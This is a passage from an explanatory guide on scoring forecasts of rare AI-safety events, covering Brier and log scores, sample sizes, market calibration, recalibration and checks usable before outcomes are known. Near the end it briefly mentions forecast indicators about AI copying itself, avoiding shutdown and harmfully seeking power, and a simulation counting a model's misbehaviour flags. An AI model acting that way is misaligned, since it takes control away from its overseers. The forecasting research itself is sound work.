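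The example prediction won't be settled until mid-2028, but a company deciding in 2027 whether to let agents approve payments needs to know that the evidence has become more worrying. The label "strengthened" conveys this quickly. Labels can also show patterns across many predictions. The tracker's author noticed that predictions about safety, security and governance were arriving early while most of those about capabilities were late, which a list of confirmed predictions alone would not have shown.

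Counting a label such as "strengthened" as a success is misleading. Before the adverse report on the example prediction came out, the forecaster put the probability of such a report at 53.35%. Counting "strengthened" as a success would therefore have given the forecaster a better-than-even chance of succeeding with a prediction that had only a 13.4% chance of coming true. In 81% of the cases where the report strengthens the prediction, no $10 million incident follows.

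More reports would give the forecaster more opportunities to claim success. If new evidence strengthens a prediction in March and weakens it in June, the forecaster can publicise the apparent success in April. The temptation to do this is greatest with claims like the hostile-goal prediction, which a judge may never be able to settle.

Counting labels would also let forecasters grade their own accuracy. "Strengthened" means only that the forecaster now gives the prediction a higher probability, while measuring accuracy requires comparing forecasts with what happened. A forecaster who misreads every test report could label twenty predictions "strengthened" in a year without becoming more accurate.

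A label may accompany a probability but must never enter the accuracy score. The register can show "18.8%, strengthened, evidence B" while the outcome is still blank. Once the judge records the outcome, the score uses only that outcome and the registered probabilities. The judge can describe how close the event came, but must mark the prediction No if any of its conditions failed. The institute did this when it ruled that the June export-control order came too late for its question.

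Confirmed predictions can distort the score if the forecaster counts them too early. A prediction can be confirmed at any time, but it usually can't be ruled out until its deadline passes. On 31 August 2026, the only two settled predictions on the invented list had both come true, a success rate of 100%. The two that would probably fail would stay open until 30 June 2027. A forecaster should therefore wait until every prediction in a group has passed its deadline before calculating how often they came true.

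## How are forecasts of rare events scored, and how many does a verdict need?

When every prediction in a group has passed its deadline, the forecaster can compare the stated probabilities with the outcomes. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on its probability and the outcome. Counting correct guesses is a poor measure for rare events, because anyone who always answers No will nearly always be right.

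### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The logarithmic (log) score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, measured in units called nats. Lower is better for both. (Some authors reverse the signs or double the Brier score, which doesn't change the ranking.)

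The example prediction would score as follows at its first probability and after the adverse test report.

| Forecast | Brier, if it comes true | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if it comes true | Log, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4% | 0.750 | 0.018 | 2.01 | 0.144 |
| 18.8% | 0.659 | 0.035 | 1.67 | 0.208 |

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes the probability is q but states p. Their expected Brier score is

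$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q. The expected log score is

$$-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

and its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). The penalty therefore falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome instead of its square, someone who believed 10% would minimize their expected penalty by saying 0%.

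### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, write the split out for yes-or-no events:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{y}_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

The n forecasts are grouped by similar probability. Group k has n_k forecasts with average probability p_k. The share of its events that happen is ȳ_k, and the share of all events that happen is ȳ. The first term is calibration error, the second is discrimination (which lowers the score), and the third is base uncertainty, which depends only on the events. The decomposition is exact when all the forecasts in each group are equal.

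Ruth, Ivo and Petra, the three invented forecasters from the discussion of calibration, answered the same ten questions, and four of the events happened.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ivo | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Petra | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Petra discriminates as well as Ivo but scores worse than Ruth. The total score alone would not show that Petra could correct her problem.

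Brier scores from different lists of questions aren't comparable. If 3 of 100 events happen, the base uncertainty is only 0.0291, so a forecaster who says 3% every time gets a far lower score than Ivo without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't.

### How the two scores treat small probabilities

The Brier score can penalise a tenfold understatement of a danger as lightly as a trivial error about a coin toss. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier score and about 0.014 nats to the expected log score. Forecasting 50.9% for an event with an even chance adds the same 0.000081 to the expected Brier score but only 0.00016 nats to the expected log score.

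The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out. If the true probability is 1%, forecasting 1.9% adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier penalty, the same as forecasting 0.1%. On the log score, forecasting 1.9% adds 0.0026 nats, about a fifth of the penalty for forecasting 0.1%.

*The problem with the Brier score* gives a more troubling case, in which an event has a 10% chance and a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) state the general result in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. For any event with less than an even chance, a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

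The Brier score penalizes false certainty only very lightly. If 3 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.0300, barely worse than the 0.0291 of one who always says 3%. On the log score, the first forecaster's penalty is infinite and the second's averages 0.135 nats.

### Should one event decide the ranking?

The usual objection to the log score is that a single surprise can outweigh everything else. Suppose Marta gives each of 100 events a 3% chance, and three happen. Sam gives two of those three a 40% chance, the third 0.001%, and the other 97 events 1% each. Sam's average Brier score is 0.017, well ahead of Marta's 0.029. But his log penalties total 14.3 nats against her 13.5, and 11.5 of his come from the 0.001% forecast.

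*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if the events are independent, this total is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole set of outcomes. Marta gave the actual outcomes about 2.3 times the probability that Sam did, a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in her favour. That verdict is defensible because Sam called an event a 1 in 100,000 chance shortly before it happened, and it is more so if a company had removed a safeguard because of his forecast.

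This result is less defensible if the judge marked that one event Yes by mistake, because Sam would otherwise have won easily. A register can limit the problem by setting a minimum forecast, such as 0.1%, so that the penalty for a rare event that happens is at most 6.9 nats. With that minimum, Sam's total would be 9.7 and he would beat Marta. Because the minimum can change the winner, the programme has to choose it before anyone forecasts. A 0.1% minimum also prevents forecasters from distinguishing a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk, which matters for catastrophes.

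Serafini and colleagues suggest using the log score where overconfidence could put lives at risk, as in an alarm system, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also favours the log score for rare events because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. A safety register should use the log score as its main score, with a floor, and publish the Brier score and its three parts alongside.

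The choice of scoring rule may matter less in ordinary cases. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) found that extreme predictions made log scores more variable, but that the two rules led to largely the same conclusions about which statistical methods were better.

### How many forecasts are enough?

A forecaster who gives twenty independent incidents a 5% chance each should expect one of them to happen. If 5% is exactly right, there is a 36% chance that none happens, a 38% chance that one does and a 26% chance that two or more do. The average Brier score is 0.0025 with no events, 0.0475 with one and 0.0925 with two. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) makes the general point that in a small sample, chance can give even perfect forecasts a worse score than expected. Whenever no event happens, a forecaster who gave each incident a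 1% chance scores better under both scoring rules.

To find out whether events given 5% really happen 10% of the time, a checker needs roughly 150 independent forecasts:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} + 0.842\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90}}{0.10-0.05}\right)^2 \approx 149$$

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the risk of wrongly concluding that a calibrated forecaster understated the danger. The 0.842 gives the checker an 80% chance of detecting an understatement when the forecaster's events actually happen 10% of the time. The same formula gives the number of forecasts needed to detect a twofold understatement at other probabilities.

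| Stated chance | True chance | Forecasts needed | Events expected if the stated chance is right | Events expected if the true chance is double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 70 | 7 | 14 |
| 5% | 10% | about 150 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 1% | 2% | about 790 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 | 8 | 16 |

As the predicted probability falls, the number of forecasts needed to test calibration rises steeply, but the number of expected events needed hardly changes. A register that expects only one or two events from its low-probability forecasts cannot show whether they are calibrated to within a factor of two. A programme that registered thirty 5% predictions a year would need five years to reach 150, and by then developers would have replaced most of the systems it began with.

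Earthquake forecasters have the same difficulty even with much more data. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 map cells, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and compared a forecast of 0.1% with one of 0.033%. They declared a winner only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. The Brier score produced no winner 79% of the time, and the log score produced none 70% of the time. They recommend doing this calculation before seeing the outcomes, to check whether the planned number of forecasts could be enough to produce a winner.

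### Linked predictions

The table assumes that the events are independent. Ten predictions about the same model family may all come true because of one weakness, or all fail because the developer fixed it. Even if each has a 5% chance of coming true, their outcomes together provide less information than those of ten independent predictions.

If twenty predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, fall into two families of ten, and the predictions in each family always come true or fail together, the chance that none come true is 90%. It would be 36% if all twenty were independent. If any come true, ten or twenty do. Either way, the register contains only two independent outcomes.

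Most links are weaker. For groups of m predictions whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ with one another, a common approximation for the effective number is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, each group provides as much information as about 2.7 independent predictions. A register of 150 predictions is then equivalent to about 41 independent ones, and it would take 555 to match 150 independent predictions. Nobody can measure the correlation from a few incidents, so a programme should say which predictions share a model family, a company or a possible cause, and report results for a few plausible correlations.

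Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied calibration in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Calibration seemed to vary greatly with the subject and the time left before the outcome, but roughly half of that variation turned out to be estimation noise once Le allowed for links between contracts on the same event.

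### Comparison with a simple baseline

A Brier score is easier to interpret when compared with that of a forecaster who has no special insight. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) divides it by the score of a naive system that always states the base rate. Ivo gets 0.20/0.24, or 0.83, and Petra gets 1.21, so she would have done better to repeat the base rate. Someone who always says 0% when 3 of 100 events happen has a Brier score of 0.0300, which looks good, but a ratio of 1.03, which is slightly worse than the naive system's.

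The base rate in these examples comes from the outcomes themselves, which no forecaster could have known in advance. A fairer baseline for a register is the estimate from past counts, recorded on the same day as the forecast. If that baseline is 13.4%, as in the example prediction, and the forecaster's final probability is 18.8%, the forecaster will score 0.34 nats better than the baseline if the prediction comes true and 0.06 nats worse if it fails. Adding up these differences over many predictions shows whether the forecaster's revisions helped.

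Dividing a score by a baseline can mislead in small samples. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* found that, in very small samples of rare events, one method did better than two others on the scaled Brier score but worse than both on the raw score.

Scoring forecasts relative to one another can favour a wrong forecast over the correct one. Earthquake researchers have ranked models with a "parimutuel gambling score", which rewards each forecast according to how it differs from the average of the competing forecasts. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is not proper when three or more forecasts compete. It also fails when each model competes separately against the same baseline. With a baseline of 0.5% and a true chance of 0.1%, the method had practically no chance of preferring the correct forecast to one of 0.033%, and a 33% chance of preferring the 0.033% forecast.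 Programmes can avoid this problem by calculating each forecaster's Brier or log score separately before comparing them.

### Getting more information from few events

The simplest way to pool rare predictions is to use wider probability bands. Suppose a register has 40 forecasts of 1%, 30 of 3% and 30 of 5%. No group is large enough to test alone, but together they imply 2.8 expected events, which the checker can compare with the number that happened. However, errors can cancel out, so a forecaster whose 1% forecasts are too low and whose 5% forecasts are too high could look calibrated.

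More events pass a lower severity threshold, so the example prediction could be supplemented with two others, written with the same rules, at $100,000 and $1 million of damage. The three predictions are linked, but success at the lowest threshold is only weak evidence about the highest. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) separates tail calibration into two checks: how often events pass the threshold, and how severe they are once they do. A register may collect enough incidents for the first check long before it has enough for the second.

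Scoring forecasts at a single threshold can reverse a ranking. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable language models scored better at the conventional threshold but worse when the score included the upper end of the same forecasts. It recommends scoring at several high thresholds or using a rule that covers the whole range.

Rates contain more information than yes-or-no outcomes, and OpenAI has used them to score forecasts of how often its models misbehave. In the simulation that recorded 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 tasks, asking only whether any flag would appear would have produced one uninformative Yes. If the flags were independent, the count puts the rate between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 1,100 tasks, so a forecast of 1 in 10,000 would clearly have been wrong.

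Scores for estimated rates must also handle estimates of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that the measures in earlier work use logarithms or reciprocals, so they are undefined when the estimated rate is zero. The paper also argues that a good measure must penalise both underestimates, which miss real failures, and overestimates, which waste auditing effort.

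### How good are forecasts below 5%?

Markets provide by far the largest samples. A price of 4 cents implies a probability of about 4%, so researchers can compare prices with outcomes. Bettors have long tended to pay too much for bets on unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that a market can be accurate overall and still have this bias.

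In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades. About 101 million were purchases below 10 cents in markets with a known outcome, covering 576,084 contracts. Their result depends on how they weight these purchases.

| Weighting | Outcome frequency minus price, below 10 cents (95% interval) | Return below 10 cents | Return below 5 cents |
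|---|---|---|---|
| All purchases pooled | −0.23 points (−0.55 to +0.09) | −19.3% | −17.9% |
| Each contract equally | +0.24 points (+0.21 to +0.27) | −6.3% | −0.5% |
| Each group of related contracts equally | +0.20 points (+0.15 to +0.24) | +4.1% | +8.0% |

In the pooled figures, buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents for contracts that won about 0.94% of the time. Below 5 cents, the pooled loss means that the outcomes happened about 18% less often than the prices implied. But weighting each contract equally makes the loss below 5 cents indistinguishable from zero, and grouping related contracts turns it into a gain. (A contract's return is its error divided by its price, so the cheapest contracts have the most effect on average returns. That is how the second row can combine a positive error with a loss.)

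Even a hundred million purchases are therefore not enough to tell whether prices of around 1% are too high. The intervals are wide partly because they allow for links between related contracts. AI questions probably fall mostly under the study's Tech category, where buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost 21%, with each of 3,647 contracts weighted equally.

The bias looks clearer on Kalshi. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) analyzed more than 300,000 contracts in *Makers and Takers* and found that cheap ones won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. But *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites research that found the reverse in some baseball and hockey betting. Le's study of 353 million trades left out all prices below 5 cents, so it provides no evidence about contracts that cheap.

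There is much less evidence about AI forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes language models as "decently well-calibrated" for events with less than a 10% chance and typically overconfident about more likely ones. It gives no separate figure for probabilities below 5%, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) collected 11,355 settled questions from Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus and kept the latest 1,614 for testing. Their calibration measure averages errors over all probabilities, so a model could score well even if its 1% forecasts were off by a factor of three.

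### Recalibrating from a short record

A forecaster with a known bias can correct it. The usual method, logistic recalibration, fits two numbers to past forecasts and outcomes:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The intercept a raises or lowers all the forecasts, and the slope b moves them away from 50% if b is above 1 or towards 50% if b is below 1. With a = −1.39 and b = 0.82, Petra's forecasts of 90% and 50% become 60% and 20%, the same as Ivo's, and her Brier score falls from 0.29 to 0.20.

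But those two numbers come from ten outcomes. If two of the last five events had happened instead of one, the fit would give an intercept of −0.41 and a slope of 0.37. Petra's next forecast of 1% would then be corrected to 11% instead of 0.6%, an almost twentyfold change in her estimate of a rare danger because of a single outcome on a question she had put at 50%.

Even with a large sample, it isn't safe to extend a correction beyond the range of probabilities used to estimate it. For political contracts between a week and a month before the outcome, Le estimated a slope of 1.83 using prices between 5 and 95 cents. Ignoring the intercept, that slope would turn a 5% forecast into 0.5%. The slope for weather contracts in their last hour, 0.69, would turn the same forecast into 12%. Anyone who applies either correction to forecasts of AI incidents is assuming that those forecasts err in the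 same way as the prices in that market.

More flexible methods can do worse when there are few events. Histogram binning, one of the older methods that Dai and colleagues review, replaces each forecast with the share of similar forecasts that came true. If none of twenty 5% forecasts came true, it would change the next 5% forecast to zero. Dai and colleagues trained their own method on 7,824 questions and tested it on later ones, but few safety programmes will have even 80 questions.

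Guthrie and Franck propose testing whether a correction is needed before making one. Their test starts with a 50% probability that the forecaster is calibrated, then compares how well the original and corrected forecasts fit the outcomes, with a penalty for the two extra numbers the correction uses. Petra expected seven events across her ten forecasts and only four happened, but the test still gives a 45% probability that she is calibrated. That figure is rough because the test uses a large-sample approximation, but it gives her little reason to trust the correction.

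Guthrie and Franck also show how to make forecasts bolder while keeping a chosen probability of calibration. By accepting a 95% probability of calibration instead of 99%, they widened the range of a set of hockey forecasts from 26–78% to 10–91%. That could suit a sports bettor, but in a safety register it would push small probabilities of harm closer to zero on very little evidence.

Until a register has dozens of events, its forecasters should leave the slope at 1 and make at most a small adjustment to the intercept. They can register the corrected probability as a second forecast before the outcome is known, and later score both. If they replaced the original forecast, they couldn't check whether the correction improved on it.

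## Can forecasts be judged before their outcomes are known?

A programme may wait years for enough outcomes to test its 5% predictions, and no one could score a correct forecast of human extinction. Researchers have therefore looked for things they can check sooner: how a forecaster revises predictions, whether the forecasts are consistent with each other, whether other skilled forecasters agree, and how well the forecaster predicts related events that resolve earlier.

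### Do the revisions match what the forecaster learned?

Someone who repeatedly makes large changes to a forecast should be learning something and end up more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in the forecast probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

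The proof takes one line. If a forecast changes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

$$(q-p)^2 - [\,p(1-p) - q(1-q)\,] = (2p-1)(p-q)$$

Possible updates must average out to the starting value, so p − q averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

Suppose the forecaster registers the example prediction at 13.4%, revises it twice, and sees the deadline pass without a qualifying incident.

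| Event | Forecast | Squared change | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 13.4% | | 0.116 |
| Adverse test report | 18.8% | 0.003 | 0.153 |
| Six quiet months | 14.6% | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| Deadline passes | 0% | 0.021 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0.026** | **0.116 removed** |

The movement is less than a quarter of the uncertainty removed. This alone doesn't show that the forecaster reacts too little, because failed predictions of rare events nearly always show too little movement and confirmed ones too much. If an incident had come at the last step, the forecast would have jumped from 14.6% to 100%, and total movement would have been 0.734, over six times the uncertainty removed. A forecaster who stayed at 13.4% until the end would have a movement of 0.018 in the 86.6% of cases without an incident and 0.750 in the other 13.4%, for an average of 0.116.

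Only an extremely volatile series of forecasts is suspicious by itself. A Bayesian who starts at 13.4% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.3, where movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Exceeding 2.3 would take about fifteen swings of 40 percentage points.

If movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average across many predictions, the forecaster probably overreacts to news or forgets the base rate when news arrives. An average shortfall suggests underreaction, or confirmation bias, where the forecaster gives too much weight to what they already believed. The equation shows that when p is below 50%, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty if forecasts tend to rise. In a register of rare events, an excess therefore means that the forecaster's small probabilities tend to rise.

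Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement in the forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random noise in the answers would have to be implausibly large to explain this excess. The habit was also fairly stable. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. A programme could tell people who show this habit that they overreact.

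The test can detect a fault that checking calibration would miss. A forecaster who bases each forecast only on the latest piece of evidence, ignoring everything before it, can be perfectly calibrated even though their forecasts swing for no good reason.

Opposite errors can cancel out, though. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster of AI incidents who overreacts to every news story and underreacts to a major breach could therefore have an average close to zero. Testing revisions after weak and strong evidence separately would help.

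The bigger problem is that the test needs a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3. If the checker follows predictions to their outcomes, that takes about 26 like the example, or about 300 that start at 1%. The example prediction's movement before its outcome was only 0.005, so a checker would need more than 600 open predictions like it. The test therefore suits a programme with a large register and frequent, sizeable revisions, which few safety programmes have.

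### Do the forecasts fit together?

Coherence checks need much less data, because two or three forecasts can contradict one another on the day they are registered. The chance of an incident by the end of 2028 cannot be lower than the chance of the same incident by the end of 2027. Conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition, must also add up to the unconditional forecast. The example prediction passes this check. It gives a 46.7% chance that agents often exceed their scope, a 25.8% chance of a $10 million incident if they do, and a 2.5% chance if they don't, which combine to its overall forecast of 13.4%.

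A forecaster who fails the check would lose money to anyone allowed to bet at their prices. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a bank will let agents approve payments, a 40% chance of a large unauthorised payment if it does, and a 10% chance that both happen. The last figure should be 20%. A trader can make three bets with the forecaster:

- Buy, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if both events happen.
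- Sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the unauthorised payment happens, with a refund if the bank never lets agents approve payments.
- Buy, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays 40 cents if the bank never lets them.

The trader starts 10 cents ahead and keeps that money in every case. If both events happen, the two $1 tickets cancel out. If the bank lets agents approve payments and nothing goes wrong, no ticket pays. If the bank never lets them, the 40-cent ticket covers the refund. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies the same idea to AI models, using a scoring rule instead of cash, and solves for the bets that earn the same amount whatever happens.

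The size of the guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are but doesn't identify which one is wrong. The forecaster could make them consistent by raising the 10% to 20%, lowering the 40% to 20%, or lowering the 50% to 25%. Each person's forecasts need to be checked separately, because multiplying a panel's median forecasts gives only an approximate result.

There is some evidence that forecasters whose predictions don't contradict each other are more accurate. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that AI agents with more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate, and that consistency can be used to rank agents before any questions resolve. FutureSearch is a forecasting company describing its own research, so the result needs independent confirmation. The link might also weaken once people use consistency to choose forecasters, because a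 developer could add a step that removes contradictions from an agent's forecasts without adding any knowledge of the world.

Conditional forecasts can be consistent with one another and still all be wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test AI models on such questions directly. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure the frequencies that the models were asked to forecast. Nobody yet knows how well skill at forecasting in Freeciv carries over to the real world.

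### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other forecasters' answers instead of the unknown outcome. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close they come to the other team's median. If everyone expects the others to try to forecast accurately, the best way to match them is to do the same.

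Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize if all three agree. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they settle on any of these answers, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if the others know that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and believe that serious modelling leads to the same answer, they have to do it too.

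The researchers first tested the method on questions whose outcomes would soon be known. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third knew that the organisers would draw its winners by lot. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person gave, the group scored against the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.03).

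This shows that the incentive can work for questions that resolve in a few weeks, but skilled forecasters would have much less to converge on for questions that resolve decades from now.

In the second study, two teams with strong records forecast US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies, including a mask mandate and a stay-at-home order. Karger and colleagues told them to assume that each policy took effect immediately. Otherwise, a forecaster might expect more deaths with a mandate because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. A question about how a new safety law would affect AI incidents has the same problem. The teams worked separately, but their rankings of the policies' effects in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

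The study's death forecasts, which can be checked against reported deaths, show that teams can agree and still be wrong. The teams' combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the toll had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The 2020 figure was at least within the range they thought plausible. The correlation covers only the ranking of policies, which could be right even though the totals were too low. Later research supported some of that ranking but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had rated the most effective single policy.

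Shared error is a serious concern for AI, where human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of unsolved mathematical problems. Some experts regard these repeated underestimates as one large correlated failure. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who noticed the mistake would score higher by repeating it.

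The same incentive would discourage someone with inside knowledge of an undisclosed incident from using that knowledge. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely, because if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This helps when the fact is in an obscure article, but not when it is a secret inside one company. Even in their study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference was small on average.

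Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, present reciprocal scoring as an addition to ordinary scores, and it makes sense to use it that way. A programme could use it to discourage careless answers to questions about 2050 or 2100, and score the same forecasters on outcomes wherever it can.

### Early indicators and conditional trees

A forecaster can also say which earlier events would change a long-range forecast, and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute collects such events in conditional trees. Each branch gives the probability of an earlier event and the forecaster's revised probability of the final event if the earlier one happens.

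In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) took human extinction caused by AI by 2100 as the final event. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters, mostly about events that would signal growing danger at successive dates. Question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their forecast of extinction if it happened.

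An indicator's value of information is how much learning its answer would change the forecast on average. The average is weighted by the probability of each answer, so a shocking event that will almost certainly never happen has little value. The institute also expresses this value as a percentage of the maximum, which is the share of the uncertainty about the final event that the answer would remove on average.

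One simple measure of a forecast's uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. In the example prediction, the testers' report will move the forecast to 18.8% or 7.2%, which on average removes 2.9% of the uncertainty. Suppose another event would raise the forecast to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening. Watching for that event would remove 1.9% on average, so the forecaster would do better to follow the test report.

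The superforecasters' most informative indicator, which was AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding ineffectively, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The next scored 3.6% and covered AI systems taking away people's rights on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

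The result is promising, but the sample is very small. The eight raters made many of their estimates in under a minute, and the popular questions were never meant to predict extinction. The scores also depend on what people expect to believe later, and those expectations may be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters update as they said they would once questions start to resolve in 2030. A forecaster who said they would raise a probability after a certain event, but then explains the event away, would fail that check regardless of what happens by 2100.

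### What would change each side's mind about AI risk?

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, to look for indicators that would narrow their disagreement. After eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they barely converged.

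One of the best indicators for 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a positive finding would move the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to demonstrations. The worried group would be reassured by a negative finding, because AI would have advanced for years without developing these capabilities. The participants' answers implied that the indicator would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

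Most of the other strong indicators mattered mainly to one side. The worried group would respond most to results about alignment, meaning whether developers can make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. The sceptics would respond most to new lethal technologies and to AI systems harmfully seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities are often debated, but they were weak indicators for both groups. A programme that tracks only the indicators that matter to one group could record dramatic evidence by 2030 without persuading the other.

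The small 5% figure isn't surprising, because each side should expect its own forecast to stay the same on average. Each side can therefore expect the gap to narrow only if it expects the evidence to move the other side's forecast. If both sides thought some indicator would settle the matter, they would probably disagree less already.

Both groups also made short-range forecasts, most of which will have outcomes by 2030. The institute leaves open how much a good record on forecasts for 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives a reason for caution: assuming that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good habit for questions about next month but may be a bad one for questions about the next fifty years.

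### A wrong level can pass every check

| Method | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Movement test | Revisions that are usually too large or too small | A wrong starting probability |
| Coherence checks | Forecasts that contradict one another | Forecasts that are all too high or too low |
| Reciprocal scoring | Carelessness, or an error peculiar to one forecaster | An error that skilled forecasters share |
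| Early indicators | Wrong short-range forecasts, or a refusal to update as promised | A wrong link between the indicator and the final event |

In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 sets of forecasts, the movement test rejected them 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected for forecasters who made no mistake.

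The same thing can happen with the example prediction. One forecaster starts at 13.4% and another at 1.9%, and they agree about what the testers' report would show. Both forecasts are coherent, and each forecaster could find a team that agrees with them. If 1.9% were the right starting point, the higher forecast would move only from 13.4% to 13.1% on average when the report came out, which is too small a change for any realistic movement test to detect.

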